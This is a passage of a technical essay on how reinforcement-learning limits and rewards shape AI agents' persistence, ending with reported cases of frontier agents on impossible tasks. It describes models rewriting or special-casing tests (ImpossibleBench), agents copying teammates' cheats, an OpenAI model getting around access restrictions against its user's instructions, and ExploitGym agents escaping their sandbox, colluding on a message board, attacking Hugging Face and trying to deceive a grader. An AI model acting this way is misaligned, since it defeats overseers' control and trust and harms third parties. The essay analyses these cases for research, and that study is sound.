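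The incentive to run to the limit disappears on questions the model never answers correctly. All the finished answers are equally wrong, so their advantages are zero with or without masking. Any habit of running to the limit on impossible questions would have to carry over from questions the model sometimes answers correctly.

The final DAPO recipe also includes a length penalty. It starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. *VL Norm* (2025) compared masking with this kind of penalty on a number puzzle, using a small model and the rest of the DAPO recipe. Masking produced the longest answers and the penalty produced the shortest, as expected from the incentives. Neither improved accuracy in that setting.

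### Masking at different limits

Two larger comparisons suggest that the effect of masking depends on the limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained eight-billion-parameter models with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model in stages, raising the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and tested masking at each stage.

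| Limit in tokens | *Tricks or Traps?* | *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear gain in accuracy, shorter answers | Clear gain in accuracy |
| 16,000 | – | Smaller gain |
| 20,000 | Little gain, longer answers | – |
| 24,000 | – | About equal |
| 32,000 | – | Lower accuracy, longer answers |

The longer answers at limits of 20,000 and 32,000 tokens fit the incentive, but the shorter answers at 8,000 do not. *Tricks or Traps?* says the strict limit encourages the model to be concise, but masking removes a penalty on length, so masking can't be the direct source of that encouragement. The answers may be shorter because a model trained with masking can learn only from answers that finish, and at 8,000 tokens those are the short ones.

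The first stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* supports the same conclusion. Average answer length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps and did not go back up. Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 48.4% to 44.6% by the end of the stage. But the model then reached 56.7% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, whereas a model that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests that the short limit taught the model to compress its reasoning, which helped when the limit was raised.

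The accuracy results make sense if masking helps only when many cut-off answers are sound. At the start of the 8,000-token stage, about 30% of answers exceeded the limit. *Tricks or Traps?* found that answers cut off at 8,000 tokens often contained long but coherent reasoning, while more of those cut off at 20,000 were repetitive or would never have ended. When most cut-off answers are of this second kind, masking removes a penalty that should apply.

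Contrary to what the incentive would suggest, a growing share of the cut-off answers were repetitive ones that failed to end as training without masking went on. With masking, this share fell and stayed low. *Tricks or Traps?* suggests that masking helps a model learn when an answer is complete, because training no longer penalizes unfinished answers as mistakes. However, because the figure is a share of the cut-off answers, not of all answers, it would also fall if masking led to more cut-offs of other kinds while the number of repetitive answers stayed the same.

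In the last stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on the 2024 AIME problems, and the model trained with masking scored 70.2%. The developers put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger on one of the two programming tests, at 48.0% against 45.1%. Shorter answers fit more easily into that test's 32,000-token limit, which could explain part of the gap. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model trained without masking still scored higher on the same test, by 48.7% to 45.7%.

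The stages differ in more than their limits. By the final one, the model had been through several rounds of training and the developers had removed most of the easy questions, so masking might hurt then because of the limit, the questions or the state of the model. Other teams' results don't show which of these is the cause. According to the same paper, the developers of Skywork-OR1 saw no clear benefit from masking even at 8,000 tokens, while those of DeepCoder thought it helped their model use longer limits later.

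### Rewards that stretch or shrink answers

Rewarding the quality of reasoning can also lengthen answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings. A second model wrote a list of criteria for each question, such as whether the reasoning relied on the recording, and scored each answer against them. As the first model improved, the second added harder criteria and dropped any that every answer met or every answer failed. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so the first model could raise its score by adding redundant or invented steps.

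To counter this, Yu and colleagues added a reward term that decreases in proportion to the length of the reasoning. They report that with both terms, the length stabilized instead of collapsing or continuing to grow. The balance depends on how the terms are weighted. If another 100 tokens would add 0.05 to the reward for meeting the criteria and subtract 0.02 for length, the model should write them. It should stop once the gain drops below 0.02.

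A length penalty also changes what happens when every answer is wrong. Suppose that four of eight wrong answers have 1,000 tokens, the other four have 1,100, and nothing else affects their scores. Without a penalty, all the advantages are zero. With even a tiny penalty, GRPO divides the small difference in score by an equally small standard deviation, so the shorter answers get an advantage of 1 and the longer ones −1. This strongly pushes the model to stop sooner on questions where all its answers are wrong. Recipes such as DAPO avoid this by discarding groups with no right answers.

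The model may give up on hard questions as well. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a charge per token can teach a model to end its answer early instead of solving the problem. Answers can also become much shorter without such a charge, as happened when one of Fu and colleagues' models learned to guess early.

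## Experiments with tool-using agents on turn limits and success-only reward

A tool-using agent gets feedback after every turn, such as an error message or a test result, whereas a reasoning model can draw only on its own reasoning. Another turn can therefore give the agent new evidence as well as another chance to succeed.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, describe a typical set-up. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do programming tasks by typing commands into a terminal. At the end of each run, an automatic grader gave a reward of 1 if all the task's tests came out as expected and 0 otherwise. The model had 32,768 tokens of context and 30 minutes per run, with no limit on turns. A run that timed out scored 0. The researchers masked only runs that failed because of faults in the network or the test machines.

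### What each limit teaches

A limit on turns encourages an agent to do more in each one, for instance by typing three commands on one line. A limit on context discourages reading, since a 10,000-token log file would use up almost a third of this agent's allowance. A time limit penalises slow commands, but its effect also depends on the hardware. Raoof and colleagues point out that a run lasting ten minutes for a small model might take an hour for a larger one that writes a fifth as fast, although both take the same number of turns. In testing, they therefore multiplied the allowed time by 2 for small models and by 16 for larger ones, up to two hours. Without this adjustment, the larger models could have looked less persistent just because they were slower.

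What the agent learns from hitting a limit depends on how the designers score the run. Suppose the agent has one turn left, its program has a 20% chance of passing, and more work won't improve the program in time. If the average score used for comparison is 0.5, the expected advantages are as follows.

| Agent's choice | Cut-off scores zero | Cut-off masked | Work graded at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
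| Submit now | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Continue until cut off | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

If an episode cut off at the limit scores zero, the agent learns to submit whatever it has before then. It doesn't learn to submit early, because a success on the last turn earns the same reward as one on the second. Masking cut-off episodes favours running out of time when the agent's program would score below average, as it did for reasoning models heading for a wrong answer. If the average were only 0.1, the same program would score above it, and the agent would learn to submit it even with masking. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) grades whatever the agent has done when it reaches a limit, so the agent gains nothing by submitting first.

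None of these rules trains an agent to report that a task is impossible, because the report scores zero like any other failure. Masking can do harm if training uses a value function that can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If the value function predicts a return of 0.3 for an impossible task, an honest report gets an advantage of −0.3, while an episode cut off at the limit is masked and doesn't affect the update. The update therefore discourages the report but not running to the limit.

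Developers may also leave slow runs out of training to save time. Yang and colleagues started 560 runs at once, trained on the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled runs came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. This could make agents more or less persistent, because training loses both slow successes that would have rewarded continuing and slow failures that would have discouraged it.

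### Fewer turns than in training

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested how much an agent's improvement depends on having plenty of turns. They trained models with four and eight billion parameters, allowing 70 turns to cross a grid called FrozenLake, 24 to complete a task by calling software functions, 10 to write a program, and 10 to query a database. The agents could revise a program after seeing test results.

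A run that used up its turns without succeeding scored zero. The prompt included the number of turns remaining, so the deadline was part of the task, and the PPO version correctly treated it as a true ending.

Zhu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds within T turns. With all turns allowed, the trained models continued to score higher than the models they started from as K increased to 128. The researchers then fixed K at 8 and reduced T. With K at 8, an agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts would score 57%, so the scores are higher than single-attempt success rates. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

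| Task | Starting model, quarter of turns | Trained model, quarter of turns | Starting model, all turns | Trained model, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Function calls | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained model did better than its starting model on every task when it had all its turns, but worse on every task when it had a quarter of them. Training hurt most in programming, even though a first submission can in principle solve any of the programming problems, whereas some grid and function-calling tasks need more turns than the shorter limit allows. The reversal depends partly on the algorithm. Under the shorter limit, models trained with PPO still beat their starting models on the grid and function-calling tasks, but all six trained models,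 covering two sizes and three algorithms, did worse than their starting models in programming.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the starting model and the trained model in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained four-billion-parameter model chose the better action in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When they deliberately introduced a mistake first, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model then solved 38.5% of the damaged programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Training had improved its recovery from errors but not its ordinary decisions. The mistakes were artificial, such as a wrong move on the grid or a program damaged by another model, so an agent might find its own mistakes harder to repair.

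A simple calculation shows how a generous limit can produce this pattern. Suppose the first submission succeeds with probability $f$, and each later revision succeeds with probability $g$ if everything before it has failed. The chance of success within $T$ turns is

$$1-(1-f)(1-g)^{T-1}.$$

With $g = 0.15$, raising $f$ by one percentage point increases the success rate by 0.85 points when the agent has two turns, but by only 0.23 points when it has ten. An agent with ten turns has little reason to be careful at the start, because it can usually fix early mistakes later.

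Training achieved this without having to teach the agent unusual actions. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting model assigned broadly similar probabilities to the trained model's individual actions and to its own. But the trained model was far more likely than the starting model to produce the full sequence of actions in its successful runs. Small changes add up over many turns. For example, if an agent's chance of continuing after each turn rises from 95% to 97%, its average run grows from 20 turns to about 33.

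### Varying the limit during training

Zhu and colleagues then tried BudgetMix, a method that changes only the turn limit. For each task, they picked one of ten limits, from 10% to 100% of the usual number of turns, and told the agent which one applied. A run that reached its limit without succeeding still scored zero.

Averaged across tasks, model sizes and algorithms, BudgetMix improved scores by 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the usual turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three-quarters. With all the turns, the gain was a little over one point. With BudgetMix, the eight-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 45.5% in programming with a quarter of the turns, up from 31.5% without it and slightly above its score before training. The average turn limit during BudgetMix training was 55% of the usual one, so the gains didn't come from more turns of practice.

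This is good evidence that a turn limit changes what an agent learns, because everything else in training stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about persistence, since Zhu and colleagues report success rates but not how many turns the agents used. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use the turn counter. Agents trained with the usual limit had always seen the same maximum in their prompts, so a much smaller maximum was new to them. Training agents with varied limits but no counter would help separate these explanations.

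Another option is to start with a short limit and raise it in stages. AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 was trained this way with token limits, and the model seemed to keep the concise style it had learned in the first stage. Starting with a short turn limit also makes the first attempt matter more early in training. But unlike BudgetMix, this schedule ends with only long limits, under which a careful start again adds little to the reward, so later training could undo what the agent learned earlier. The agent also can't succeed in the early stages at tasks that need more turns than the limit allows.

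### More turns and more success

T1 is a 122-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent that works in a computer terminal. Tencent first trained it to imitate recorded runs, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, with no penalty for extra turns. Another turn was therefore worth taking whenever it might lead to one more passed test, even if the model could not complete the whole task.

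Yang and colleagues recognised this incentive after the number of turns grew out of control in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. They also report that turns grew past 50 without levelling off even with an additive length penalty. In the main training run, they used no length penalty, and the average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then stayed there.

They compared three versions of the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks.

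| Version | Average turns | All tasks solved | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 43.8% | 56% | 20% |
| After imitation | 31.5 | 49.4% | 58% | 30% |
| After reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 64.0% | 78% | 33% |

The paper gives the evaluation limit as 60 turns in one place and 500 in another, so the turn counts are more useful for comparing the versions than as exact figures.

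Reinforcement learning tripled the number of turns, but most of the extra successes were on medium tasks. On hard tasks, the success rate rose by only about three percentage points. In six tasks that T1 failed, it used 164 to 473 turns before timing out, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had more context and could reason before acting, so the comparison isn't a fair test of when each model stops. Still, we would expect long failed runs from T1 because its training gave no reward for stopping early.

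### When an agent forgets what it has tried

In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 for a different reason. When a run grew too long for the model's context, the agent was supposed to summarise its history and continue from the summary. But the requested summaries didn't fit in the space, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full one failed. The agent had to continue with only a short fragment of its history, so it repeated finished work, and more runs hit the time limit.

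The ring of ten keys shows how forgetting can look like determination. If one of the keys fits, an agent that remembers its failures needs 5.5 tries on average, while an agent that forgets them and picks keys at random needs 10. The difference is greater when no key fits, because the agent that remembers runs out of untried keys after ten failures, while the forgetful one still has no evidence after a hundred that the box won't open. In the stopping model, likewise, an agent that should quit after 21 failures never will if it loses its memory every 15 attempts.

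Yang and colleagues warn that a length penalty might shorten the runs but would not fix this, because the agent would still not keep track of what it had done.

Ordinary summaries can also lead to more turns, as Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* when they trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. This is partly because summaries let a run continue after its full history would have filled the context. In their alternative, ECHO, the agent writes a short numbered note after every turn. When space runs out, it selects the notes it still needs.

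| Training method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.9% |
| Summaries | 36.1% |
| ECHO | 43.4% |

ECHO took fewer turns than the method with summaries, so here a shorter run went with better results.

However, ECHO changes the learning rule as well as the memory. Standard group-average training reinforces every turn in a successful run, including searches that contributed nothing. ECHO instead reinforces the final part of the run, the earlier turns whose notes the agent selected, and the writing and selection of those notes. It also drops negative advantages. Its agents may have searched less because of the better memory, the more selective credit, or both.

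### Action loops

Agents can also repeat themselves when they can still see that it isn't working. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, give examples from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. In one, an agent trained by reinforcement learning repeats a command that isn't allowed, getting the same error message each time, until its steps run out. In another, the agent goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave without completing its task.

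Both agents would score highly on a simple count of steps, but they persisted without making progress. If an invalid command will always fail in the same situation, sending it ten times provides no more evidence than sending it once. Under a completion reward, the nine wasted steps do not reduce the agent's reward unless they prevent it from succeeding later.

Dupty and colleagues add a fixed penalty whenever the environment returns text the agent has already seen during the run. They assume that all invalid commands produce the same message, so every invalid command after the first incurs the penalty, even one the agent hasn't tried before. They report that the penalty increased success and reduced invalid and repeated actions in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop.

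The penalty resembles the per-attempt penalty in the stopping model, but applies only to steps that reveal nothing new. If the agent can stop, quitting becomes better than continuing once only such steps remain. Like a length penalty, it also gives different rewards to attempts that all fail, so the agent can learn to avoid loops even on impossible tasks.

The penalty would not stop an agent that keeps finding new but irrelevant information. It compares exact text, so a clock in the terminal's output could keep it from applying. It could also discourage sensible repetition, such as rerunning a test to confirm that a program still works.

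### The same limits with different tasks

Raoof and colleagues changed only the tasks used for reinforcement learning, keeping the reward, limits and starting model the same. Training on short programming puzzles lengthened the average run from 40.5 turns to 53.3, while training on freelance-style jobs shortened the average run by 11%. They appear to have measured the first change on software repairs and the second on financial research, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

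They suggest that the puzzles rewarded thoroughness because the agent could solve some of them but struggled to improve further. The agent trained on the other jobs had often been stuck repeating malformed commands, and it learned a more direct approach. This fits the stopping model, in which the best time to quit depends on both the mix of tasks and the reward.

The puzzle-trained agent's runs eventually became too long. Its average reward peaked at about 0.51, then fell to about 0.14, with around 80% of runs timing out. Training continued to move towards long runs even though each timeout scored zero, which should have discouraged them. A reward that favours finishing on time does not guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

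The researchers used a version saved before the collapse. It solved 18 software repair tasks that the starting model had failed and failed one that the starting model had solved. Its results also show why it matters whether unfinished runs count.

| Average score on software repairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs only | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| All runs, with unfinished ones scored zero | 0.19 | 0.33 |

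These figures imply that the share of runs that finished rose from about 29% to 61%. The newly finished runs tended to be on harder tasks, so the average among finished runs fell even though the agent solved more tasks overall. If an update had counted only finished runs, this improvement would have looked like a decline.

### Copying long runs

An agent can also learn persistence by imitation, without any reward. In most of their experiments, Raoof and colleagues trained models to reproduce recorded runs by another model, usually GLM-4.7. They got better results when they kept only runs with at least five turns. Longer runs contain more text to learn from, so the researchers repeated the comparison with about 145 million tokens in each training set.

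| | At least five turns | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 9,859 | 14,470 |
| Software repairs solved | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Smaller terminal tasks solved | 18.4% | 17.1% |

The difference on the smaller terminal tasks could be due to chance, but the other gains are larger. Extra training text can't explain them, because both models trained on the same amount.

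A recorded run has at most one ending, so the model trained on longer runs saw about a third fewer examples of stopping. We would expect it to stop less readily, but Raoof and colleagues don't report how many turns it took. The short recordings might also have been poor examples for another reason, such as ending with a careless answer. A related experiment gives some reason for caution about length, because tasks that drew long responses from GPT-5 and tasks that drew short ones both made better training material than random tasks.

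Imitation can make agents take fewer turns, as it did for T1, whose average fell from 41.1 to 31.5. It can also determine whether reinforcement learning works. When Raoof and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, their agent solved 1% of the software repairs after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.7% when they included it. Imitation may supply the first successes, which the reward then reinforces.

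### What each comparison isolates

The experiments differ greatly in how well they separate one cause from another.

| Comparison | What changed | Did it measure turns? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, BudgetMix | Only the turn limits, which the agent could see | No |
| Raoof and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Only the training tasks | Yes, apparently on different tests |
| Raoof and colleagues, imitation | Length and number of recorded runs, with equal tokens | No |
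| Yang and colleagues, failed summaries | Memory, without a matched comparison run | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues, ECHO | Memory and the learning rule | Yes |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewarding only success. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their model with a success-only reward, which scored 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 64.0% for T1. But the two also differed in their starting models, training tasks and part of the training method, as the researchers acknowledge. To test the reward's effect on persistence, they would need to change only the reward and count how many turns each agent takes before stopping on tasks known to be impossible.

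## What has been observed in frontier agents on impossible tasks

Companies rarely disclose the episode limits, discounting and rewards they used to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Outsiders can't retrain these models with one setting changed, so they have to infer causes from how the finished models behave. The clearest evidence comes from tasks that their creators know are impossible to solve without cheating.

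### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made ordinary programming tasks impossible by changing the tests that check a solution. In one version, they changed a single expected answer. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written description over the tests. A program that follows the description cannot pass, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheat.

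The tasks were 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs of real software, each made impossible either by changing one expected answer in the tests or by making the tests contradict each other. The models could edit the test files, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one changed answer. Some models rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

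The cheating rates reported for repair tasks may be too low. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 66 of the 348 contradictory repair tasks because their changed test files were broken. If GPT-5 passed none of those 66, it cheated on about 67% of the rest. But a model could have passed some of them by rewriting the broken files, and leaving them out would then raise its rate by less.

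A cheating rate doesn't measure persistence directly, because a model can cheat on its first attempt or work honestly until its turns run out. But one finding by Zhong and colleagues bears on why agents break rules when they are stuck. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, though the researchers had expected more cheating on harder tasks. They suggest that even cheating on a hard task may require a model to understand a lot of code first.

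### Giving the model a way to stop

In the standard set-up, a model couldn't end a task by reporting a flawed test. The strictest instructions told it to stop and explain if it found one, but the software returned a list of failures after each failed submission and asked for another, up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues then added a real stop action, a phrase that requested human intervention and ended the run at once. The table shows how this action and the wording of the instructions affected GPT-5 on tasks with contradictory tests.

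| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stop action added | Repairs | 54% | 9% |

The cheating rate of another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49% to 12% with the stop action. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The models also solved slightly fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

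The drop of 45 percentage points in cheating seems more likely to have come from telling GPT-5 of an acceptable way to finish than from ending its runs early. Ending runs early could account for part of the drop, because an agent can't cheat after its run has ended. An agent with a 7.5% chance of cheating at each of ten submissions would cheat in 54% of runs. But averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating only from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating must have happened by the first submission, so ending runs early can't easily explain a drop this large.

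Nobody retrained the models for this comparison or rewarded them for flagging a task. The result therefore reflects what they had already learned to do when given a way to stop. It doesn't measure how a reward for stopping would change their behavior.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar programming problems, each with one faulty test, and allowed agents to report the fault. Most of the experiments used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In a later experiment, agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the instructions didn't say how their work would be accepted, and in 30 of 68 when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The rule against cheating and the agents' training were the same in both conditions, so the one added sentence changed their behaviour.

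Other agents' work had an even larger effect. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and been accepted, 94% cheated too. Seeing six teammates submit honest code and fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. Warnings from an honest teammate reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a highly capable agent can still stop. This evidence is not enough to rank developers, though, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

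### A model trained for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a Paul Erdős conjecture open since 1946. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their test environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits.

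In one case, OpenAI asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model, as part of a public competition, and to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The competition's instructions were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published its work. Earlier models had given up on that step.

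The task was possible, and the model had already found its improvement, but it persisted for an hour with an extra step that its user had ruled out. A step count would measure that persistence without showing that the work was unwanted.

OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, but the new model was also more capable, and capability alone can change when an agent should stop, even if the objective stays the same. In the earlier example with a charge of 0.01 per attempt, an agent whose attempts succeed 10% of the time on solvable tasks should quit after 21 failures. If its attempts succeeded only 1% of the time, it should not try at all, because the expected reward from the first attempt would be 0.005, which is less than the charge. The earlier models may have stopped partly because they were unlikely to succeed.

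Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better helped them stay within their limits for longer. An agent that has forgotten a prohibition can look like one that is determined to defy it. Similarly, Tencent's agents repeated finished work when they lost their summaries.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

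### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case also came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task gives an agent a known flaw in a program, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some agents left their isolated test environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

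In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

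Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them took part in the attack. They agree that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led the agents to the board.

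The tasks that no model has solved are not necessarily the impossible ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same share applies to the tasks, at least 269 of them can't be solved as intended, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had solved some of these tasks by an unintended route. Some of the 198 may also be solvable but very hard, and an agent could reasonably keep working on those by permitted means.

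Difficulty and running time are also hard to separate. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one that can't solve it may run for days, which gives it many more chances to come across a message board. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance per hour of finding the board, whatever its task. An agent that finishes in two hours has a 2% chance of finding it, and one that runs for 100 hours has a 63% chance, even though both have the same tendencies. So the 93% figure doesn't show that impossibility made agents more willing to break rules.

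The comparison by reasoning effort is somewhat stronger, because OpenAI chose how much reasoning each agent was allowed. OpenAI reports that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their environment and eventually join the board. If the same mix of tasks ran at every level of effort, task difficulty can't explain this. But agents that work longer have more time both to find the board and to grow desperate, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

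Most agents with unsolved tasks did not join the board, either. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 runs were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have been on unsolved ones, so at least 73% of the agents with unsolved tasks never joined. This estimate doesn't show how many of those that never joined stopped honestly and how many used up their allowance. Wijk and colleagues also can't tell, because nearly all their transcripts came from agents that had used the board.

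About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But without knowing how many runs each model was given, we can't treat the split as evidence about persistence.

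We also don't know how long the agents would have continued. Early on 12 July, a large share of those on the board stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. The time they spent is only a minimum, as it was for the students whom the experimenter interrupted after 30 minutes.

### What the agents thought the grader wanted

Many agents kept going after working out that their tasks were impossible. The agent that founded the message board reached that conclusion about seven hours after discovering the feature it would use to send messages, then asked for help on the board. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

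The agents carried on partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the hidden text for any task without exploiting the intended flaw, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a second check of their transcripts would reject answers obtained this way. They spent the following days trying to deceive that check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

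If the agents had understood the scoring correctly, their runs would probably have been much shorter, but not more honest. They would have submitted the answer they had and finished. They persisted because of what they thought would earn a passing score, as in Vaid's experiment with the sentence about acceptance.

Some agents did agree to end their own runs. The group wanted to learn about the grader through experiments that would probably ruin the chances of any agent that ran them, and it recruited agents with little allowance left. One agent with a very large allowance left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is close to the calculation in the stopping rule, with the benefit to other agents replacing a reward for stopping. It counts against the idea that these agents simply ran as long as they could, although one agent also wrote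 that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget.

No agent tried to tell a human about the problem. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to report it and didn't look for one. GPT-5 had been in a similar position in ImpossibleBench before it was given the phrase that called for a human, but no one has tested whether such an option would have worked here.

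These accounts depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, most of which other AI agents read for the investigators. Wijk and colleagues warn that those readers made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The claim that the agents misread the grader is easier to trust than a claim about any single motive, because it fits how hundreds of them spent their time.

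### How training could have rewarded it

The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI looked into this, and its examples suggest that the training objective could have led to the behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself access it was not meant to have, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks like this one, but can't guarantee at the scale of its training that every task can be solved in the intended way. This kind of forbidden probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

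When a task is impossible only by permitted means, an agent can still earn the reward by breaking the rules, unlike on a task that nobody can complete at all, such as the unsolvable olympiad problems. Suppose eight agents attempt a task that is impossible only by permitted means. Seven stop and report the obstacle, and the eighth completes the task by a forbidden method. Group-average training gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65 and each of the honest reports an advantage of −0.38. The update teaches the model to keep looking rather than stop.

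Such tasks also give an agent reason to expect more from another hour of searching than the task's designer supposes, if blocked tasks in training often had a hidden way through. The agent could then persist on a hopeless task even if it learned correctly, because its training tasks were different from the one it now faces.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because OpenAI found the trend by reviewing past runs, and many other things change as a model trains. To test the explanation directly, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the faulty tasks and one without, and compare how long each works on tasks known to be impossible.

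### Rewarding a safe stop

If training taught agents that an honest report gets no reward, the natural remedy is a grader that rewards them for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. To encourage early stopping, the grader has to give more reward for early reports or penalize extra work, because a fixed reward doesn't make an undiscounted agent stop any sooner if its attempts carry no penalty. The grader should also withhold the reward from an agent that broke rules before reporting.

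A grader that rewards agents for reporting broken tasks needs a record of which tasks are broken. If it gives a reward of 0.5 for any claim that a task can't be done, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a sound task gets more expected reward by declaring it broken. If it rewards only claims it can confirm, a false report on that task gets no reward. Developers can build confirmed cases by breaking tasks on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks would be a poor choice, since rewarding reports on all of them could teach a model to abandon problems that are only difficult.

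OpenAI's published plan for reinforcement learning includes training models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures, and adding reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. Instructions can also make a large difference without retraining. In early tests on ExploitGym, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they used the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. However, this measures rule-breaking, and an agent could follow the rules and still work on a hopeless task for days.

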